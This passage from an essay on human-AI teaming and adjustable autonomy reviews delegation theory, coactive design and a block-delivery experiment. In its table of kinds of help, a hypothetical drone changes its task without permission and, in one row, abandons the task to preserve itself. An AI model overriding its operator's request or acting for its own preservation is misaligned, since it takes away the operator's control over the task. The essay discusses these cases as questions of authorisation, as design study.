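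Definitions of teaming vary in strictness. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* treats human-autonomy teaming, a concept it credits to a review by O'Neill and colleagues, as central to the field. It reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, which also involves some social bonding. Few of the adjustable systems in use would qualify. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* uses a looser definition that the survey drone could meet today, requiring only a person and an autonomous agent with distinct, recognised roles and a shared objective.

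Raising a machine's level of autonomy doesn't steadily bring it closer to being either a tool or a teammate. In the scheme by Feng and colleagues (2025), the user is a collaborator when the agent has moderate autonomy and an observer when it has the most. The experiment *Teammates Instead of Tools* called its software agents "teammates" at every level it compared, including one at which they didn't help identify targets.

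### What changes when a task is left open

At the 1999 symposium on adjustable autonomy, Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, offered a theory that covers both tools and collaborators. A client delegates a task to a contractor. The task is a pair,

τ = (α, *g*)

where α is an action and *g* is the result it should bring about. In closed delegation, the client specifies the action completely, as in "fly along this road at a height of 60 metres". In open delegation, the client gives only the result or an abstract task, as in "find out whether the road is passable". The client can even leave open whether to act at all: "warn me if anything looks wrong".

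The contractor gains autonomy when the client specifies less, hands over more decisions or checks less of the work. These can vary separately. An operator might let a drone choose its own route but still inspect every picture, or fix the route and trust the drone to report whether it got the pictures.

Delegation in this broad sense doesn't require a partner. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, the client counts on something that the contractor will do anyway. For example, a rescue team might plan its day around pictures from a drone that has no information about the team. In strict delegation, the contractor agrees to do the task, and both sides know about the agreement.

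Open delegation is often unavoidable, because the client lacks the local information needed to specify the action. But it forces the contractor to work out what would actually help. Suppose an operator tells a drone to photograph a bridge from upstream, to find out whether trucks can cross:

| Kind of help | What the drone does |
| --- | --- |
| Literal help | Photographs the bridge from upstream |
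| Overhelp | Also photographs the road on the far side |
| Critical help | Finds the Sun in its camera and photographs the bridge from downstream instead |
| Critical overhelp | Photographs the bridge from downstream, and the far road too |
| Hyper-critical help | Detects an approaching storm and flies home without a picture, to save itself for its owner |

People expect literal help from a tool. Falcone and Castelfranchi want "a real collaborator, not a simple tool", and a collaborator sometimes has to do more than its client asked, or less. They accept the drawback that a more intelligent contractor is less obedient and more likely to produce something its client didn't expect.

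Even well-meant help can cause a conflict. The drone may disrupt a part of the plan it doesn't know about, such as a second drone already flying downstream. It may be wrong about what its action will achieve, or it may not be entitled to change the task. In this theory, a contractor is entitled to do something if both sides know that the client is committed to not opposing it. The same photograph from downstream can therefore be welcome initiative or disobedience, depending on what the two sides have agreed. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, later studied when either side should modify a delegation.

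In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, OpenAI's Model Spec allows a model to propose critical help but generally not to give it on its own authority. Under Microsoft's draft code, too little help is better than unauthorised help.

### Has the question only moved?

A sceptic could argue that adjustable autonomy doesn't settle whether a machine is a tool or a teammate, because the question comes up again when the machine has to change levels. To do that well, the survey drone has to judge whether its camera is good enough to identify a person, and show the operator what it is about to do. If the operator wants a picture that the drone can't get in time, it may have to propose an alternative. Klein and colleagues ask the same of team players, who must judge their own competence, signal their intentions and negotiate.

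Somebody also has to decide when the machine may go against a person's wishes:

| What the machine does | Example | What the policy's author has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declines | A pain relief device refuses another dose for 6–10 minutes | Who can lift the limit |
| Interrupts | An office assistant asks whether its user will make a meeting | Which decisions are worth a question |
| Overrides | A fighter pulls out of a dive | Whether the pilot can cancel the recovery |
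| Changes the task | A drone photographs a bridge from the other side | Whether it must ask first |

A machine can decline a request or negotiate without having a colleague's rights and duties. The pain relief device declines requests that exceed a limit its designers built in because an overdose can kill. A planner that reports that a road search would take six minutes less without its deadline is negotiating in a simple way, but it has no stake in the answer.

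Engineers can build the other abilities as functions too. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say designers should include two fundamental characteristics from the beginning. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. Neither characteristic requires the machine to have standing, meaning that people owe it reasons or that its objections count for their own sake.

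The reply is weaker against the Basic Compact. Klein and colleagues want an agent to understand and accept the team's goals, and it isn't obvious that a program can accept anything. In practice, though, an operator needs to know whether the drone will keep working towards the shared goal when conditions change, and give warning if it can't. Engineers can test that without deciding whether the drone is committed to the goal or only behaves as if it were.

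So the sceptic seems right that the design problems of teamwork recur, but wrong to conclude that solving them turns a machine into a teammate. These problems are largely questions of entitlement, which people can settle by deciding what authority to grant.

The two camps are also closer in practice than in their slogans. Shneiderman's design rules call for a continuous display of what matters, actions that users can reverse, and reports on progress and completion. These would also help a drone meet Christoffersen and Woods's two requirements. The camps still disagree about how to think of the machine. Klein and colleagues believe that people need to understand it as an agent taking part in the work. Shneiderman believes that this picture distracts designers from what computers do better than any person, such as searching huge amounts of data. A fair test would have designers from each camp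 build a system for the same job and compare how well people worked with it.

### Designing for interdependence

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) describe an approach of the same name that starts from the ways people and machines rely on one another. They think the level of autonomy is the wrong place to start. In their long experience of building adjustable systems, they found it hard to identify what to adjust and when, because a change in one place affects the whole system in ways that are hard to predict. Dividing work into separate tasks also leaves out the work that people and machines do jointly.

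They distinguish hard dependencies, which the parties have to manage to do the work at all, from soft ones, which offer a chance to do it better. A designer lists the parts of a job, rates how well each party could do each part alone, then rates what the others could add. For the survey drone, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Part of the job | The drone alone | What the operator could add | Dependency |
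| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold position in wind | Reliable | Nothing | None |
| Load a first-aid kit | Unable | Has to load it | Hard |
| Tell people from sheep | Usually right | A second look at the picture | Soft |
| Choose which streets to survey first | Able | Knowledge of where people live | Soft |

The designer then works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. For the operator to give a picture a second look, the drone has to send it with enough surrounding detail, and the operator needs a quick way to answer. A system that assigned "tell people from sheep" to the drone at one level and to the operator at another would not let them do it together.

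Support can also create new dependencies, so adding capability can increase the need for coordination. A guide dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner has to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, once a drone can detect people and ask about them, somebody has to be available to answer.

### Four levels of autonomy and some coloured blocks

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) tested what happens when designers add autonomy and neglect coordination. In a simple computer game, 24 students each worked with a software partner to find coloured blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither player could see the other, or any block outside the room they were in. The software never made a mistake in its own task, but it only told the student when it had finished a task and shared nothing else.

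Every student played at four levels:

| Level | What the person had to tell the software |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Every single step, such as going to a room and then entering it |
| 2 | Small groups of steps, such as going to a room and entering it |
| 3 | Which colour to find or deliver; the software chose where to look |
| 4 | Only to start; the software decided everything else |

As the software's autonomy increased, the students found it less demanding to manage but were less aware of what it was doing. At level 4, the two players sometimes carried blocks of the same colour, which rarely happened at other levels, and the software blocked the student's way into rooms far more often. Players lost ten blocks in total, five at level 4 and three at level 1. Most students (63%) thought the team did best at level 3, and only 17% chose level 4. One student liked level 3 because it was automatic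 but still left the person in control.

The evidence on speed is much weaker. Average completion times improved up to a point and then got worse, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). They also report that 83% of the 24 students were not at their fastest at level 4, but that is only two students more than the 75% expected by chance if all four levels were equally good.

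A larger experiment might have found an effect. Johnson and colleagues estimated that run times varied by about 160 seconds, compared with penalties of around 30 seconds for errors such as duplicated work. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation and runs are independent, an experiment would need roughly 450 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second difference between two levels.

The experiment shows that more autonomy can bring more coordination errors without a clear gain in performance, but not that it must do so, because the researchers deliberately left out nearly all communication. A message such as "fetching the red block" might have prevented much of the duplication at level 4. No version of the game included such messages, so the experiment can't show how much coactive design would have helped.

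*RT4T*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a second experiment that suggests what was missing. Twelve people played the game in all-human teams of various sizes and could talk freely. About 60% of what they said was progress updates and information about where the blocks were, none of which they needed to finish the game. When the order of the blocks became more complicated, progress updates became the most common kind of message. People evidently found these exchanges useful, though a machine that copied them could easily overload its operator.

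### How machine teammates compare with human ones

Reviews of later research suggest that machines still lack some of what makes people good at working together. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports that teams of people and autonomous agents coordinate less well than all-human teams, especially when something unexpected happens. It attributes this partly to agents that don't anticipate what their partners need. The review also describes decision aids for navy ships that can vary their support from manual to more automated modes. This adds flexibility, but the crew still need to know what the aid will do in situations that are new to both.

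According to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, whether giving AI more autonomy helps or harms depends on how people and machines share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them, and whether people still feel that the work is theirs. People often find working with AI less meaningful and motivating than working with another person, and they tend to regard the AI as a subordinate. This fits Miller's model better than the hope for machine colleagues. But these are views of today's systems, and they could change as the systems do.

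### What designers can settle, and what they can't

A company can build a survey drone with adjustable autonomy without deciding whether to call it a tool or a teammate. It can specify who sets the drone's level of autonomy, which decisions the drone makes alone, what it shows the operator, and how the operator takes over. Shneiderman would want these things in a good tool, and Klein and colleagues would want most of them in a team player. But making autonomy adjustable also commits the company to treating the drone's independence as a permission that people grant and can withdraw, which suits a tool or a subordinate better than an equal partner.

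Adjustability doesn't settle how far the drone may go in serving interests that its operator hasn't mentioned. A policy can let it photograph the bridge from another angle and forbid it to fly home early, but the policy's author has to decide which such actions to allow. Adjustability also doesn't settle whether the drone may direct people. Warning a rescuer about a falling wall is uncontroversial, and even a smoke alarm gives warnings. Assigning rescuers to streets would give the drone authority over people, and no setting for the drone's independence determines whether it should have that authority.

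Responsibility is another point of dispute. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* argues that people will need policies for shared accountability to apportion blame when missions fail. Bradshaw and colleagues' view that only people bear responsibility is easier to apply, because a company, unlike its drone, can compensate a family whose house the drone missed.

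Designers also have to decide what they will lead operators to expect from a machine. If a company calls its drone a teammate, an operator beside a flooded river may assume it will warn of rising water, even though it only looks for people and reports a low battery.
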